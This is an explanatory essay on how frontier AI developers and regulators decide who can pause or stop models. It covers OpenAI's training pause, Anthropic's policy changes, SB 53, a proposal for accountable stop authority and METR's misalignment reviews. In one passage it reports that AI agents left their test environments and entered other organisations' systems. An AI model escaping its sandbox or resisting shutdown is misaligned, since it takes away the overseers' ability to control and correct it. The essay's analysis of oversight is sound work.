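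| Who advises? | In-house experts and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms |
| What can the board do? | It normally learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve some decisions in advance | It can review a decision, reverse it or order a different course |
| Who changes the policy? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or designee decides |

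OpenAI's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group therefore has influence but no stop authority.

Anthropic's board must approve a decision in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve it too. This second check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so he may end up judging whether his own decision needs their approval.

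Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 is less specific. It leaves approval to the appropriate corporate governance function and does not identify who approved any particular model. An earlier version gave examples of such functions, including the company's AGI Safety Council.

### A pause at OpenAI

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development for safety reasons. A month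 earlier, OpenAI had paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping suspicious activity. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much better than relying on someone to act on an employee's email, because the teams are expected to pause the activity when they are in doubt. The announcement doesn't specify who decides if the three teams disagree.

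The pause shows that OpenAI can stop its own training and is sometimes willing to. But the company also decided when to resume, and it had not kept its policy up to date. In 2025 it expected to revise the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. By August the company had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra was at that level in cybersecurity, but was still promising the revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September.

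Who does this work is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Changing the standards

Both companies have changed their policies in ways that relaxed or narrowed a commitment, and they have published their reasons.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
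|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework | Persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
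| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its "ASL-3" security had to withstand | The dangers at that level did not warrant protection against them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its commitment to meet certain safety standards whatever its rivals did | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
| July 2026 | Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all regular staff, and promised them to at least 200 employees | Some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

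Several of these reasons are good. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of policy versions that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that the extra time had improved them. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, and outsiders could not check whether that was the right interval. Anthropic has also strengthened its policy at times. In April 2026, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

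The most important change to Anthropic's policy came in February 2026. Its first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. It can still choose to pause at other times.

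Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected its move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, but it also shows that a promise provides little assurance when the company that made it can withdraw it.

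Anthropic argues that the world may become less safe if one careful company stops and the others continue. It may well be right, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its commitment to pause before it needed to. It could have kept the commitment and let the board and the trust waive it, on the record, if the situation did arise.

OpenAI has a narrower exception of this kind. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

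On paper, Anthropic controls changes to its policy better than OpenAI does, because its chief executive can't make them without the board. At OpenAI, one person can approve both a release and the standard for judging it, although the board may intervene afterwards. Neither company needs an outsider's consent, whereas a medical device maker must go back to the FDA to change the tests in its approved plan.

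### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

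These laws make it riskier for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but they let it weaken the framework openly, and no official has to agree that the justification is good. The 30 days run from the change, so a developer could also release a model under a weaker standard before the public learned that the standard had changed. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy by the day they take effect.

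The laws may not cover changes to the policies that matter most. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it satisfies SB 53 with a separate document, published in May (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal duties. A change to either company's main policy therefore probably wouldn't trigger the 30-day rule unless the company also changed the documents it uses to comply with the law.

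Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses for these laws, the legal department oversees updates and presents material ones to two boards "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The framework also summarizes how OpenAI complies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it covers harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of risks. This shows that outside rules can restore something a company has dropped, although OpenAI describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory.

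### "Who Can Say No?"

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) agree that models should never resist shutdown, but object that this rule does not settle who is able to shut a model down and who decides to do so.

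Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to act when they should. On this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or recommend does not have control. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume that engineers can build a working off switch, and focus on the people responsible for using it.

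They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

A checkable answer names a person with authority over the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop in this way should say so. OpenAI's August announcement comes fairly close because it describes a recent two-week stop, but it doesn't name who ordered the stop or who could lift it.

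For each important decision, the company would keep a record with five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who made the decision;
4. whether anyone could still stop and undo it;
5. what happened afterwards.

The company would start the record before acting and include earlier choices, such as which incidents to class as minor, because these may have made the outcome almost inevitable by the time of a release. The public would see a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning. The names of people who had objected would go only to an outside supervisor, so that a junior employee could object safely.

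The supervisor would be a team working inside the company with the same access as employees. All participating developers would contribute to a fund that pays the team, and an independent body would administer the fund. The team would take a concern to a named executive, then the board, then the independent body, with a deadline at each step. A person who did not report to the chief executive could block training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set capability level, and agents operating outside a test environment.

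Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of permanent access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that the evaluators would still lack independent funding and the power to stop anything.

### Two clocks

The third question leads to a proposal that a company publish two numbers for each new model: how long the model took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. The company would also publish a rule for what the reviewers must finish before the next major step.

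Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the company has built six models but the team has reviewed only three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model is ready. Hiring more teams to review separate models would not remove that delay, so the company would have to make the reviews faster or wait for them.

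Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about "review debt" than about the point where checking takes longer than building. Review debt builds up when a company starts its next model before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last one. They do not treat the point where checking overtakes building as a danger line, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The building and review clocks would show the pressure, while the published rule would determine when to pause. The company could manipulate both clocks by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly, so the supervisor would eventually run them.

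### Would it work?

The person named as responsible for a decision can take blame that belongs to many people. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the named person for a release would usually be the chief executive, who has far more control than the driver in Uber's test car had. The risk of unfair blame is greater for more junior staff, such as an engineer who classed an incident as minor because her team had an hour to look at it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging the process rather than the outcome, so that a reasonable decision that turned out badly would not ruin anyone. They admit that this only reduces the problem, and that people who are too exposed to blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

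A company could also write its records for show, as TSB's executives did with their nearly identical attestations. It might invite mild objections, answer them and record the exchange as a healthy debate. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than counting challenges. But a company could easily inflate that number with trivial changes, so someone independent would have to read a sample of the records.

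The disadvantage of going first is harder to deal with. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to take only the first of their plan's three steps now. A developer can publish its decision-makers, summaries of its records and its time limits without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Contracts would later give the supervisor the power to order stops, but stops on training and release would bind companies only once enough of them had signed. Legislation would follow. This answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because no company would have to pause before others had agreed to do the same.

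But a published summary showing that an executive overrode a warning would help anyone suing the company, while a rival that kept no such record would have less to fear. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that hospitals, banks and investors will prefer developers whose decisions they can defend. They concede that if buyers don't ask for this, the first company to adopt the plan will pay for better governance and gain nothing. They offer no evidence that buyers do ask, and the 50 older safeguards they list, from football referees to bank capital rules, are analogies rather than tests of the plan. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the plan.

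Even so, a developer could publish the first set of answers within weeks. I think the names alone would make this worthwhile, because they would show which powers nobody holds.

### What outsiders can do now

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has looked more closely at Anthropic than most outsiders can. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.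 Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites the estimated doubling in the pace of improvement as a reason for binding rules.

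Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy therefore requires an outside reviewer to examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. But the company asks for the review within 30 days of sharing the report, and the review doesn't have to be complete before the board sees the report or anyone uses the models. METR had no power to stop anything, though its work made the public better informed and may have influenced Anthropic.

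The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to audit against. Kornbluh includes the accord, which has been described as "morally binding", in a list of the industry's promises to police itself. An auditor that a company hires can normally report a weakness but not halt a release, and an internal safety team has only the authority the company gives it.

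Governments can also restrict access to models. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Since August the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Kornbluh describes proposals that would go further, including one in an expert report for California's governor that would require developers to prove they can shut a model down and let the state order a shutdown. But officials who can block a model also need published criteria, evidence and a way for the company to appeal, or their decisions will be as hard to check as the developer's own.

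### Three dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to tell them what is wrong. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

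The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

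These statements don't establish who is right. A developer has to protect information that could help attackers or competitors, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate confidentiality rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about an outside evaluator may keep quiet.

Existing protections mostly cover complaints inside the company or to the government. OpenAI lets employees report suspected violations of its Preparedness Framework through an internal policy. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient for them, promises protection from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal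 authorities or people in the company with authority to investigate. METR is not among these recipients, so a researcher who gave it confidential evidence without permission might not be protected.

A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in its contract with an evaluator what employees may share and who decides in doubtful cases. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would already have access to the information, so an employee could point out a problem without leaking anything. Someone outside the company should also review any decision to dismiss an employee who has recently spoken to the supervisor.
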